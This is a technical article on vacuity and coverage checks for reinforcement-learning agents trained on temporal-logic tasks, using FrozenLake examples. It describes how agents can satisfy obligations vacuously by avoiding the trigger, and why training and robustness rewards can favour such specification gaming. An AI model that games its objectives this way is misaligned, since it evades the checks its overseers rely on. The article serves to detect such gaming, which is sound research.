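# Vacuity and coverage checks for reinforcement learning agents trained on temporal-logic tasks

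## Temporal-logic tasks and how they can be satisfied without being tested

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Usually an engineer writes the reward by hand. In one branch of the field, the engineer instead writes the task as a formula of temporal logic (a notation for statements about how events unfold over time, such as "reach the goal and never enter a hole"), and software turns the formula into a reward. One reason for doing this, according to Bansal's *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, is that a reward for a long task is hard to get right, and a bad one can spoil the learning. Another is that the formula can also serve as the standard for testing the finished agent.

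Many such formulas contain a rule of the form "whenever A happens, B must follow". An agent can satisfy this rule by keeping A from ever happening, which leaves untested whether it would do B. People who verify hardware designs encountered this problem decades ago and developed the vacuity check to detect it. They also developed the coverage check, which looks for behaviour that no specification constrains. Researchers have only recently begun to study whether the two checks carry over to trained agents. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) reports the only direct experimental study so far, and most of the theory behind it concerns circuits and programs.

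### States, policies and episodes

FrozenLake is a standard test problem in which a player crosses a grid of ice squares, some of which are holes, from a start to a goal. According to *Frozen Lake*, the game's reference page in Gymnasium, a library of standard test environments, the player has four moves and receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The game ends when the player reaches the goal, falls into a hole or runs out of time, which takes 100 steps on the 4×4 map. By default the ice is slippery, and a move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time. Bacchiani's experiments use a deterministic version, in which every move goes in the intended direction.

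In reinforcement learning, the player's square is the *state*, a move is an *action*, and one full game is an *episode*. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The rule may be random ("go right with probability 0.7, down with probability 0.3"), and if episodes have a fixed length, it may also depend on the step number. The states, the actions, the rewards and the probabilities of landing on each square after each move make up a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

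A policy's score is its expected return, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode, averaged over all the episodes the policy might produce. Learning algorithms look for a high-scoring policy without knowing the probabilities in advance. Q-learning, the default in Bacchiani's experiments, keeps a table whose entries estimate how much reward will follow each action in each state at each step. After every move, it shifts the entry for that move towards the reward just received plus the highest entry available from the new state.

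Formulas refer to facts about states, such as "goal" or "hole", rather than to the squares themselves. A labelling function maps each state to the set of facts true there, which is empty for most squares. The sequence of these sets over one episode is the episode's *trace*.

### "Always", "eventually" and "next" on a trace that ends

Linear temporal logic began as a language for programs that run forever. Episodes end, so Bacchiani uses the finite-trace version of the logic, with three main operators:

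- G p, "always p": p holds at the current step and at every later step up to the last.
- F p, "eventually p": p holds now or at some later step, the last one included.
- X p, "next p": there is a next step, and p holds at it. At the last step of a trace X p is false, whatever p is.

Some formulas change meaning when a trace has a last step. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must keep returning to each of two offices forever, written GF office1 ∧ GF office2, where ∧ means "and". *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi) points out that on a finite trace, GF p is true exactly when p holds at the last step, because no later step remains in which p could hold. The patrol formula would then require the robot to finish in both offices at once. Conditional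 rules such as G (p → F q) keep their natural meaning, which here is that whenever p holds, q holds then or later.

Bacchiani's running example adds two labels, *act* and *reset*, to the grid and sets this task (¬ means "not"):

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G (act → F reset)

The player must reach the goal, never enter a hole, and ensure that reset follows whenever act occurs. The third requirement is an *obligation*, with act as its *trigger* and reset as its *response*.

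Two paths on Bacchiani's map reach the goal in eight moves without touching a hole. The first passes through act and later through reset, while the second avoids act. Both satisfy the formula and earn the same reward from the game. Suppose the first path reaches act at step 3, reset at step 6 and the goal at step 8, and the second touches neither act nor reset.

### From formula to automaton to reward

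The player's square does not show whether a reset is outstanding, since a player one move from the goal may or may not have crossed act earlier. A reward that depends on history breaks the Markov assumption, and *Do It for HER* (2026) notes that classical learning methods do not apply to it directly. The usual solution is to enlarge the state by converting the formula into a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the trace one step at a time, and pairing the automaton's state with the environment's. The pair holds all the history that matters, so ordinary algorithms such as Q-learning work on it.

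Bacchiani gets the same effect by *progression*, in which the program rewrites the formula after each step into what the rest of the trace must satisfy. The first path starts with the whole formula, and blank squares don't change it. At step 3 the label act adds the requirement F reset, which the label reset removes at step 6. At step 8 the goal removes F goal, leaving two standing rules (no holes, no act without a reset) that a trace ending there satisfies.

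The resulting automaton has five states. Four represent the combinations of whether the goal has been reached and whether a reset is outstanding, and the fifth is a dead state for traces that have touched a hole. The only accepting state is "goal reached, nothing outstanding". Since the standard game stops at the goal, a player who arrives with a reset outstanding can no longer satisfy the task. The path through act visits three of the five states, while the path around it visits only the start state and the accepting state.

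The automaton can now be used to reward the agent. *Reward Machines* (2020) describes the popular early method of translating the formula into a state machine, rewarding the agent when the machine reaches an accepting state, and learning on the paired states. In its strictest form, this is an *acceptance reward*, a fixed reward at the end of an episode if the trace satisfied the formula and zero otherwise. (*Skill Machines* (2022) gives a reward of 1 on each accepting transition, which is equivalent here because the game stops at the goal.) The average acceptance reward is proportional to the *satisfaction probability*, the chance that an episode under the policy satisfies the whole formula. Bansal defines learning from logical specifications as maximising this probability.

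The acceptance reward is sparse, so an untrained agent acting at random may play for a long time without receiving any reward or any hint of how to improve. Designers therefore often add *shaping*, which is extra reward during the episode for progress towards satisfying the formula. *LANTERN* (2026) describes rewarding each change of automaton state as the alternative to rewarding only accepting states, and *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) builds monitors that output a number at every step. The game's ordinary reward, which does not depend on the formula, is called the *native reward*.

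Both eight-move paths receive the same acceptance reward and the same native reward, because both end in the accepting state and at the goal.

### Replacing a part of the formula

Anyone can see that the reset rule mattered on the first path but not on the second. For longer formulas and thousands of episodes, an engineer needs a mechanical test. In the one from hardware verification, the engineer replaces one part of the formula with something harder to satisfy and checks the same trace again. If the trace still passes, that part made no difference, and the trace satisfied the formula *vacuously*.

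Whether replacing a part with true or with false makes the formula harder to satisfy depends on the part's *polarity*. Ball and Kupferman, in *Vacuity in Testing*, determine polarity by counting the negations that apply to the part. A part under an even number of negations has positive polarity, and replacing it with false makes the formula harder to satisfy. A part under an odd number has negative polarity, and replacing it with true has that effect. For example, act → F reset is shorthand for "¬act or F reset", so act has negative polarity because it is under one negation, and reset has positive polarity because it is under none.

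Trying only true and false may look like a shortcut. Beer and colleagues, who gave vacuity its first formal treatment, required that the formula survive *every* possible modification of the part, and there are infinitely many of those. But when the part occurs just once in the formula, as Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi, in *Coverage Metrics for Formal Verification*, explain, the two constants are enough. Making a positive part true at more steps can only help the formula, so false everywhere is the worst case, and a trace that survives the worst case survives the rest. (Labels that occur several times, with mixed polarity, have no single worst constant. Ball and Kupferman describe two ways round this: testing each occurrence separately, or testing all assignments of truth values to the part along the trace. In the FrozenLake formula every label occurs once and the two ways agree.)

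Now replace reset by false. The obligation becomes G (act → F false). Since F false never holds, the implication can be true only where act is false, and the obligation shrinks to G ¬act. The whole *strengthened formula* is

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G ¬act

or in words: reach the goal, avoid the holes, and never let act occur. The path round act passes this harder test, so its satisfaction of the original was vacuous in reset. The path through act fails at step 3, so on that path reset was needed. A policy that takes the path round act is a *trigger-avoiding policy*.

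Replacing act by true instead turns the obligation into G (true → F reset), which is equivalent to GF reset. On a finite trace, this requires only that reset hold at the last step, whether or not act ever occurred. Both paths end on the goal square, so both fail the strengthened formula unless that square also carries the reset label. By this test, then, act mattered on both paths. That is correct, but it doesn't help catch avoidance, because on the path that goes around act, what mattered was that act never occurred.

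| Path | Original formula | With reset replaced by false | With act replaced by true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through act, then reset | satisfied | violated | violated |
| Round act | satisfied | satisfied | violated |
| Through act, no reset | violated | violated | violated |

To find trigger-avoiding behaviour, one has to replace the response. Replacing the trigger detects something else, a response that comes regardless. A cleaning robot that ends every episode on its charger satisfies "whenever the battery warning appears, the robot must eventually reach the charger", and the warning has nothing to do with it. (Ball and Kupferman carry out both replacements on a request-and-acknowledge rule for systems that run forever. There, putting true for the request yields a demand for acknowledgements without end, a far heavier condition than its finite-trace counterpart.)

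The test is uninformative for the other two parts of the FrozenLake formula, goal and hole. Replacing goal with false, or hole with true, produces a formula that no trace can satisfy. Under the test, goal and hole therefore count as having mattered in every successful trace, whatever policy produced it.

### Witnesses

A *witness* for a part of the formula is a trace that satisfies the original formula but violates the strengthened one. The path through act is a witness for reset, unlike the path around act. *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* (1999) introduces the idea with the rule "every request is eventually followed by a grant", for which an interesting witness is a run that satisfies the rule and contains a request. This matches the definition above, because replacing the grant with false turns the rule into "no request ever occurs", which a run violates exactly when it contains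 a request.

In hardware verification, the verdict applies to a whole design. A *model checker* explores every possible execution of a model of the design and either confirms that all of them satisfy the formula or returns one that does not. A design passes vacuously if all its executions also satisfy the strengthened formula, so a single witness, an execution that violates the strengthened formula, shows that the pass is not vacuous. With a fixed start square, ice that does not slip and a policy that never randomises, there is only one execution, so the verdict on the trace is also the verdict on the policy. If any of these involves chance, some episodes may be witnesses and others not, and a yes-or-no verdict no longer shows how often the part of the formula being checked mattered.

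### Coverage: changing the system instead

Vacuity checks alter only the specification, while coverage checks alter only the system. *Sanity checks in formal verification* (Kupferman, 2006) argues that the two are in many respects the same check, since each repeats the verification on a slightly altered input.

In the basic version that Chockler and colleagues describe, the engineer picks one state of the design, flips the truth value of one label there, and rechecks the original formula. If the formula now fails, it covers that state with respect to that label. If it still holds, the design could have had the opposite value there and still satisfied the specification. In their example, a small design issues grants to two users, and every grant to the first must lead to a grant to the second. Switching off a later grant to the second user breaks this rule, so the formula covers that state.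 Switching off the first user's grant doesn't break the rule, because it then holds vacuously. Chockler and colleagues add a second measure for such cases, *vacuity coverage*, which counts a state as covered if the formula holds only vacuously after the flip.

The same flips are easy to do by hand on the grid. On the path through act, deleting the reset label breaks the formula, while deleting the act label leaves it true but vacuous. The path around act has neither label to delete, but adding act to any square on it breaks the formula because no reset follows, so the formula still constrains that path by forbidding act on every square the player visits. Turning any visited square into a hole breaks the formula on both paths, so a tally that did not record which label had changed would show full coverage for each. Coverage of an obligation therefore needs to be measured on that obligation's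 own labels.

### The origin in hardware verification

Engineers first knew the problem as *antecedent failure*, in which the condition of an "if … then" rule never comes true. Practical experience led Beer and colleagues to develop a formal check for it in the late 1990s. According to Ball and Kupferman, they found that when engineers first ran a model checker on a new design, about 20% of the specifications typically passed vacuously. Every such pass revealed a genuine mistake, whether in the design, in the specification or in the model of the environment.

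The 20% comes from practitioners' experience with first runs on new designs and is not an estimate for trained agents. Agents can also control the trigger in a way that circuits cannot. In the circuits that Ball and Kupferman model, the environment supplies the inputs and the circuit must react to all of them. The circuit cannot avoid a request, so a missing request usually means there is an error in the model of the environment. The FrozenLake player decides whether to step on act, and training selects the player's behaviour according to the reward it earns.

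## What vacuity means when a policy behaves randomly

In the classical vacuity check, a single witness rules out a vacuous pass, however improbable that witness is. This is a problem for any policy that includes randomness. For example, a FrozenLake player may have learned the path around act. During training, Bacchiani's learner explores by making some moves at random, and the share of random moves falls from 30% to 2%. Even at 2%, each of the four moves has a probability of at least 0.005 at every step, so the eight-move path through act and reset has a probability of at least 0.005⁸, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹. The player will practically never take that path, but it is still a possible run and a witness for reset, so the classical check does not report a vacuous pass.

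Strictly speaking, the check does not apply here, because the classical definition covers only systems that satisfy the original formula in every run, and the same noise sometimes moves the player into a hole. Turning exploration off after training helps only if the environment is also deterministic.

Piribauer, Baier and colleagues (2021) extended the definition of vacuity to probabilistic systems in *Quantified Linear Temporal Logic over Probabilistic Systems*. They reassign the truth values of a part of the formula along the trace in the least and the most favourable way. If neither reassignment changes the satisfaction probability under any policy, that part does not affect the formula. The original formula no longer has to hold with certainty, so the definition still applies when the agent occasionally falls into a hole.

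For the rule G (A → F B), the least favourable values of B leave the requirement "A never occurs", and the most favourable values leave a rule that always holds. The two probabilities therefore differ by exactly the probability that A occurs. But the verdict depends only on whether this difference is zero, so a trigger with probability 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ counts as much as one that occurs in every episode. (The check can also be expensive. For a system with no choices left open, Piribauer and colleagues prove that it needs exponentially more memory than ordinary model checking as formulas grow. If the part occurs only once, replacing it by true and by false gives the two extremes directly, and the extra cost disappears.)

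In *How Vacuous is Vacuous?*, Gurfinkel and Chechik also found a yes-or-no answer insufficient, so they proposed degrees of vacuity that describe which parts of a formula are vacuous, alone or jointly. For a random policy, we also need to know how often those parts are vacuous.

### Three quantities

Consider a fixed policy and an obligation with trigger A and response B, and let Pr be the probability over the episodes that the policy produces. Three quantities describe how the policy deals with the obligation:

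- Trigger rate: t = Pr(A occurs at least once).
- Compliance when triggered: c = Pr(every A gets its response | A occurs), where the bar means "given that".
- Conditional vacuity score: V = 1 − Pr(the audited part mattered | the episode satisfied the formula).

The conditional vacuity score is Bacchiani's. A part matters in an episode if the trace is a witness for it. Since every trace that satisfies the strengthened formula also satisfies the original, the score is a ratio of two ordinary probabilities:

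V = Pr(strengthened formula holds) / Pr(original formula holds)

Bacchiani divides by the satisfaction probability so that frequent failure does not make a policy look non-vacuous. Suppose a player never steps on act but reaches the goal in only one episode out of ten. The strengthened formula then holds in a tenth of all episodes, which suggests little vacuity even though every success was vacuous in reset. Dividing by the satisfaction probability, also one tenth, gives the correct score of 1. If the policy never satisfies the formula, the score is undefined because there are no successes to examine.

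No trace can satisfy the strengthened formulas for goal and hole, so both parts score 0 whatever the policy does. Bacchiani flags such parts as sanity checks and does not count their scores as ordinary evidence.

Compliance needs careful interpretation when A can occur several times in one episode. A single B after the last A is enough if the required response is "eventually B", but each A needs its own B if the response is "B at the next step". A policy that responds correctly to each A with independent probability 0.9 satisfies the next-step rule in only 35% of episodes where A occurs ten times. For such rules, engineers should also report compliance per occurrence of A.

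When the whole task is the single rule "whenever A, eventually B", an episode fails exactly when A occurs and goes unanswered. This has probability t(1 − c), and the strengthened formula, "A never occurs", has probability 1 − t. So:

Satisfaction probability = 1 − t(1 − c)

V = (1 − t) / (1 − t(1 − c))

### A rare trigger and an ignored one

Suppose A occurs in 1% of episodes and B follows half the time. Out of 10,000 episodes, 9,900 contain no A, 50 contain A followed by B, and 50 contain A with no B after it. The policy satisfies the rule in 9,950 episodes, so its satisfaction probability is 0.995. In 9,900 of those episodes, the response made no difference because A never occurred, so the conditional vacuity score is 9,900/9,950, or about 0.995. Compliance when triggered is 0.5, because B follows in 50 of the 100 episodes that contain A.

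An engineer who saw only the satisfaction probability would think this policy nearly perfect, although it fails half the time when the rule applies. The vacuity score shows that the successes provide little evidence about the response, but the score barely depends on how good the response is. It would have been 0.99 if B had always followed and 1 if B had never followed.

Suppose A occurs in half of all episodes and B never follows. The other half satisfy the rule, but only because A did not occur. Every success is vacuous, so the score is 1. A policy that always avoids A gets the same score, because the score counts only successes and leaves out the episodes where A occurred and the policy failed.

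| Policy | Trigger rate | Compliance when triggered | Satisfaction probability | Conditional vacuity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never meets A | 0 | undefined | 1 | 1 |
| Rarely meets A, always responds | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Rarely meets A, responds half the time | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Often meets A, always responds | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Often meets A, never responds | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

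At a given trigger rate t, the score rises as compliance falls. It is 1 − t if the policy always responds to the trigger and 1 if it never does. A high score may therefore mean that the policy avoids the trigger, often fails to respond to it, or both.

For a task with only one obligation, the satisfaction probability P and the score V are enough to separate these cases, since t = 1 − VP and c = P(1 − V)/(1 − VP). In practice, this calculation is sensitive to small errors. Rounding the score of the policy with the rare trigger to 0.99 gives a compliance of 0.67 instead of the true value of 0.5.

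When a task has more than one requirement, even an exact vacuity score can mislead. Suppose a FrozenLake player steps on act in half of all episodes and always resets, but falls into a hole after resetting in nine out of ten of those episodes. When it avoids act, it always reaches the goal safely. Then 55% of episodes succeed, 50% without act and 5% with it, so the vacuity score for reset is 50/55, or 0.91. The score is high because the player usually falls into a hole after resetting, even though it triggers the obligation often and complies every time.

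A report on an obligation should therefore state the satisfaction probability, the trigger rate and the compliance when triggered together, and add the conditional vacuity score. If the trigger rate is 0, the report should mark compliance as undefined, since either 0 or 1 would describe behaviour that nobody has observed. The vacuity score is still useful for parts of a formula that have no trigger. In one of Bacchiani's tasks, an agent may fetch coffee and mail in either order, and the score for one order is the share of successes that did not depend on that order. Determining whether the agent had any alternative requires a separate calculation of the environmental floor.

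### Computing conditional probabilities

Once the policy is fixed, the policy and the environment together form a *Markov chain*, a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities and has no choices left. Andrés and van Rossum (2008), in *Conditional Probabilities over Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems*, introduced a temporal logic with statements of the form "the probability of φ, given ψ, is at least a". On a Markov chain, they compute this probability by division:

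Pr(φ | ψ) = Pr(φ and ψ) / Pr(ψ)

Standard tools can calculate both probabilities if the states record enough history. The FrozenLake automaton's states do not, because the automaton returns to its start state after a reset and loses any record of whether act has occurred. Adding a yes-or-no flag to the state, set permanently at the first act, solves this.

Baier, Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Computing Conditional Probabilities in Markovian Models Efficiently*, offer an alternative that builds the condition into the chain. They delete every state from which the condition can no longer occur. They then multiply the probability of each remaining move by the chance of meeting the condition after the move, and divide it by the chance before the move. Suppose a player goes left with probability 0.1 and right with probability 0.9, and later triggers A with probability 0.055 on the left and 0.005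 on the right. The overall trigger rate is 0.1 × 0.055 + 0.9 × 0.005 = 0.01. In the new chain, the player goes left with probability 0.1 × 0.055/0.01 = 0.55 and right with probability 0.45. A is now certain to occur, and from then on the chain uses the original probabilities. The probability of complying in the new chain equals the probability of complying in the old one given that A occurs. The new chain also shows where triggered episodes come from. In this example, 55% come from the left, although the player goes left in only 10% of all episodes.

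A conditional probability is undefined when its condition has probability zero, so its value must be set by convention. Andrés and van Rossum set the minimum conditional probability to 1 and the maximum to 0 when no policy can make the condition occur. In a Markov chain built from a policy that avoids the trigger, the requirements "compliance is at least 0.9" and "compliance is at most 0.1" therefore both hold automatically. Because a compliance requirement can itself pass vacuously, an engineer who writes one should add a minimum trigger rate.

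The calculation is harder when the policy has not been chosen and the engineer wants the best or worst compliance that any policy could achieve. The engineer then has to optimise the ratio of the probability of "A and a response" to the probability of A, because optimising the two probabilities separately can give the wrong answer. Suppose there are two policies. The first always meets A and responds half the time, while the second meets A in a tenth of episodes and always responds. The highest compliance is 1, which the second policy achieves. But the highest probability of "A and a response" is 0.5 and the highest probability of A is 1, both from the first policy, and dividing one by the other gives 0.5.

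Andrés and van Rossum give an example in which this has an odd consequence. With probability 3/4, the process enters a branch where both the condition and the desired event are certain. With probability 1/4, it enters a state where the policy has two options. Under the first, the condition holds half the time, and the desired event follows in half of those cases when the example's parameter is set to 1/4. Under the second, the condition holds a tenth of the time, and the desired event never follows. From that state alone, the first option gives the higher conditional probability. Over the whole process, however, the second does, 30/31 against 13/14, because it makes the condition hold less often in the branch where the event can fail.

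If the condition is a trigger, a policy can raise its compliance by avoiding the trigger wherever it would respond badly. High compliance combined with a low trigger rate is therefore worth checking further, as is a high satisfaction probability.

Andrés and van Rossum showed that the best policy never needs to randomise, but may need to remember whether certain events have happened. Their method for finding it took exponential time. Baier and colleagues reduced this to polynomial time for conditions and goals of the form "eventually reach one of these states". Their method restarts every run that can no longer meet the condition, which has the same effect as discarding episodes without the trigger and trying again.

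These restarts add loops that slow down the standard solvers. In *Fast Computation of Conditional Probabilities in MDPs and Markov Chain Families*, Češka, Junges and colleagues (2026) avoid restarts by guessing a value λ and testing whether some policy makes Pr(φ and ψ) − λ Pr(ψ) at least zero. If so, the maximum conditional probability is at least λ, and otherwise it is lower. With λ = 0.75, the bold policy gives 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25 and the timid one gives 0.1 − 0.075 = 0.025, so the maximum is at least 0.75. Each test halves the remaining interval, so nineteen tests locate the maximum to within a millionth. Češka and colleagues report that their method is up to several orders of magnitude faster than restarting. On models without cycles, each test takes time proportional to the size of the model. Models of fixed-length episodes have no cycles if the state includes the step number.

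### Which vacuous passes deserve attention

A correct vacuity result may not matter to the engineer. In *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*, Ben-David and Kupferman discuss a traffic light with the rule G (car → F green), meaning that every approaching car eventually gets a green light. Many traffic lights turn green periodically whether or not a car is waiting. Such a light still satisfies the rule when "car" is replaced with true, so the check reports a vacuous pass even though the light works as intended. The engineer could tighten the rule to "green again and again", but engineers often apply the same rules to many designs, including lights that wait for cars. The cleaning robot that always ends on its charger is a similar case.

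False alarms of this kind are a practical problem. Ben-David and Kupferman report that designers' impatience with vacuity results led some tools to show only particular kinds. The two researchers propose ranking the results by how likely the strengthened formula is to hold by chance. In their model, a random run is infinite, and at every step a fair coin decides whether each label is true. A result ranks higher when the strengthened formula is less probable, because it is then more surprising that the system satisfies it.

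The rule G (req → F ready) has two strengthened formulas, G ¬req ("no request ever") and GF ready ("ready infinitely often"). In an endless series of coin flips, G ¬req has probability 0, so it ranks highest, while GF ready has probability 1 and ranks lowest. A low-ranking result may still be informative, since a system that satisfies GF ready has a regularity its designer may not know about.

Practical experience supports the top of this ranking. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues (2015) report in *Vacuity in practice* that, in their experience, passes in which the trigger never occurs always indicate a problem in the model, the environment or the property. Their experience is with model checking, where a missing trigger is usually a mistake. It may not apply to agents that have a good reason to avoid a trigger.

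The ranking is coarse for rules that begin with "always". Ben-David and Kupferman prove a *0/1 law*, under which a formula G φ has probability either 0 or 1 in the coin-flip model. If φ has any chance of failing, then it fails at some point in an endless run with probability 1. Other formulas can have probabilities in between. For example, the formula p, which concerns only the first step, has probability 1/2. Since most specifications in practice begin with "always", most results would receive one of only two ranks.

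Ben-David and Kupferman therefore suggest two refinements. One is to measure the drop in probability from the original formula to the strengthened one. The other is to remove the outer G before comparing, so that the probabilities describe a single starting point. They apply both to a rule with an eventual response and a rule with an immediate one:

| Original rule | Strengthened formula | Its probability | Drop from the original | Drop without the outer G |
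|---|---|---|---|---|
| G (a → F b) | GF b | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| G (a → F b) | G ¬a | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| G (a → X c) | GX c | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| G (a → X c) | G ¬a | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

Both refinements rank avoiding the trigger highest for the eventual response, but for the immediate response they do not distinguish it from a response that always comes, whether or not the trigger occurs. An engineer looking for trigger-avoiding policies would have to check for G ¬a separately when the response is immediate.

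Calculating the exact probability of a formula is *PSPACE-complete*, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the formula's length. Even deciding whether the probability is 0 or 1 is this hard. Ben-David and Kupferman therefore also give an estimate that takes time proportional to the formula's length. It starts with 1/2 for each label and works outwards, multiplying the probabilities on either side of an "and" as if they were independent. The formula "p and not p" thus gets 1/4, although its true probability is 0. They argue that most such errors are useful. For instance, the estimate for "always, p or not p" is 0 when the correct value is 1, so the result ranks too high and draws attention to a part of the specification that imposes no constraint.

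The coin-flip model leaves out a trained agent's policy and environment. The labels in the agent's trace depend on its moves and on the map, and training has selected those moves for reward. "Never act" has probability 0 under endless coin flips but probability 1 under a policy that always avoids act. The rank is the same whether the agent learned to avoid act, the map makes act unreachable, or avoiding act is sensible.

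Finite episodes also move the probabilities away from 0 and 1. An eight-move game passes through nine squares, so coin flips would satisfy "never act" with probability 1/2⁹, or about 0.002. They would satisfy GF reset, which here depends only on the last step, with probability 1/2. GF reset is still the more likely of the two, but the probabilities now depend on episode length. Ben-David and Kupferman raise a related point about runs that repeat a short loop forever. "Always p" has probability 1/2 for a loop of one step and 1/4 for a loop of two.

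A closer equivalent for agents would replace the coin flips with random moves in the agent's own environment, which would distinguish between passes that coin flips rank the same. If the trained player never steps on act but a random player does in 40% of episodes, the difference needs explaining. If act lies in a corner that a random player reaches once in 10,000 episodes, it is unsurprising that the trained player never steps on it.

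## Why training can favour policies that avoid the trigger

If a trained player steps on act much less often than a random player does, training has pushed the policy away from the trigger. One possible reason is that an acceptance reward is the same whether the player avoids act or steps on it and complies with the reset rule. If the response can fail, avoidance has the higher expected reward. The learner may also discover avoidance before any other way to succeed. Some designers replace the acceptance reward with a measure of the margin by which an episode satisfies the formula, and that margin can grow as the agent moves away from the trigger.

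### Equal reward for avoiding and complying

Balakrishnan, Jakšić and colleagues (2022) prove in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Automata-encoded Objectives* that, for agents that learn on pairs of environment and automaton states, the average acceptance reward depends only on the satisfaction probability. Two policies with the same satisfaction probability therefore earn the same average reward, even if the trigger occurs under only one of them.

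Both FrozenLake paths satisfy the formula with certainty, so a policy that takes either path, or picks between them at random, is optimal. Optimal policies can therefore have any conditional vacuity score for reset from 0 to 1.

The same problem arises in *reactive synthesis*, in which software builds a controller directly from a specification. The specification often has the form "assumptions → guarantees", meaning that the controller must keep its guarantees if its surroundings behave as assumed. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, set out the payoffs that this implication creates:

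| | Assumptions violated | Assumptions met |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantees violated | 1 | 0 |
| Guarantees met | 1 | 1 |

They compare the controller to a coach who promises to win a match if no player gets injured, and who can keep the promise by injuring a player. In their formal example, the controller must grant every request at the next step. It may assume that requests never stop coming and that no new request arrives before the last one is granted. A controller that never grants anything makes these two assumptions incompatible, so it satisfies the formula. *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) describes a practical case in which a forklift sometimes stopped and did not move again. To find out why, the engineers had to trace the controller's transitions back to the specification.

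When several policies are optimal, which one a learner ends up with depends on the order of its experiences, the starting values in its table and how it breaks ties. Bacchiani's convergence test does not distinguish between these policies, because it requires the learner to come within a millionth of the exact optimum, and both avoiding and complying policies can do that.

### A response that sometimes fails

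Suppose an agent chooses once between two routes. The left route never triggers the obligation and always succeeds. The right route always triggers it, and the response then succeeds with probability 0.9. With an acceptance reward of 1, the expected reward is 1 on the left route and 0.9 on the right.

An agent that goes right with probability t has a satisfaction probability of 1 − 0.1t, so the only optimal policy is never to go right. This would be true even if the agent responded successfully 999 times in 1,000, because never going right avoids any risk of a failed response.

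Learning can amplify the difference. In Bacchiani's set-up, each update moves a table entry 40% of the way towards the latest result. If both routes have entries close to 1, a single failure on the right lowers that entry to about 0.6, and the agent then goes left except when it explores. With 2% random moves and two options, it goes right in only 1% of episodes, so it gets very little practice there, even if practice could have raised compliance from 0.9 to 1. Once exploration stops, the trigger rate is 0 and compliance is undefined.

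Exploration can also make a response risky in an environment where nothing else is random. Bacchiani uses SARSA, a relative of Q-learning, as a cross-check. SARSA updates each entry towards the value of the move the agent actually makes next, even if that move is random. If a random move between act and reset can spoil the response, SARSA learns a lower value for stepping on act. Q-learning leaves out this risk because its updates use the value of the best next move.

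### The first success

When the response is perfectly reliable, avoiding the trigger and responding to it score equally well, so chance events early in training may decide which policy the agent learns. One hypothesis is that training favours avoidance because an agent acting at random is more likely to find it first. An agent that never touches act only has to reach the goal safely, while one that touches act must also find reset afterwards.

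For example, suppose a random player reaches the goal safely in 2% of episodes, crosses act in half of those, and goes on to cross reset in a quarter of that half. Then 1% of all episodes succeed by avoiding act and 0.25% succeed by complying, so the probability that the first success avoids act is 0.8.

If every entry starts at 0, the first success raises the entry for the final move to 0.4. The next time the player makes the move before it, that move's entry rises to 0.16, and so the value spreads back towards the start. A player that usually picks the highest entry will then tend to repeat the route that has already succeeded.

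Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that if table entries start too low, a learner may keep repeating poor moves it happened to try early on, and then only random exploration can make it try others. Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Policy Optimization with Temporal Logic Constraints*, trained an agent to travel between red, yellow and green regions while avoiding a blue one, with extra native reward for visiting purple regions. Without shaping, the agent settled for the nearby purple regions and ignored the formula.

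Neither result shows that the first success determines whether the agent avoids the trigger or complies, and there is a reason to doubt that it does. The FrozenLake automaton returns to its start state after a reset, so if the two paths share their last few squares, a success on one also raises entries that the other uses.

Three experiments would test the hypothesis:

- Record whether the first success in each training run contains the trigger, and check whether this predicts the final policy's trigger rate.
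- Begin half of the runs with a recorded avoiding success and the other half with a complying one of the same length. A difference in the final trigger rates would show that the first success has a causal effect.
- Start every table entry at 1, the highest possible return. Untried moves then look as good as a known success, so an early success should matter less.

The third experiment changes how long discovery takes, as well as its order. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2011) notes that low starting values can make the time needed to find a goal grow exponentially with the number of states and actions, while high starting values keep this growth polynomial in deterministic environments. A fair comparison would therefore train both groups until they converge.

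### Rewards based on robustness

Signal temporal logic extends temporal logic to quantities such as distance and speed. Each formula has a *robustness*, written ρ, which is positive if the formula holds and negative if it fails. The size of ρ is the margin by which the formula holds or fails. For example, "distance greater than 2" has robustness 3 at a distance of 5.

Fixed rules combine these numbers. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller value and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the lowest value over time and "eventually" the highest. Since "A → B" means "not A, or B", its robustness, as Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, define it, is:

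ρ(A → B) = max(−ρ(A), ρ(B))

The first term measures how far the trigger is from being true, and the second measures how well the response holds. The agent gets credit for whichever is larger.

Suppose a delivery cart is trained on the rule "whenever you are within 2 metres of a person, keep your speed below 1 metre per second". At 1.5 metres from a person and 0.6 metres per second, the trigger has robustness 0.5 and the response 0.4, so the rule's score is max(−0.5, 0.4) = 0.4. At 5 metres and 3 metres per second, the score is max(3, −2) = 3. The cart was already complying, but moving away increased its reward. Within 2 metres of a person, the highest possible score is 1, which the cart gets by standing still. It scores higher than that whenever it stays more than 3 metres from everyone.

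An acceptance reward would give these two carts the same reward. A robustness reward favours avoidance, by a margin that depends on the choice of units. If the designer measured distance in centimetres, staying 5 metres away would score 300. Li and colleagues say designers need to put the different parts of a formula on a common scale, and they did this by hand in their own work.

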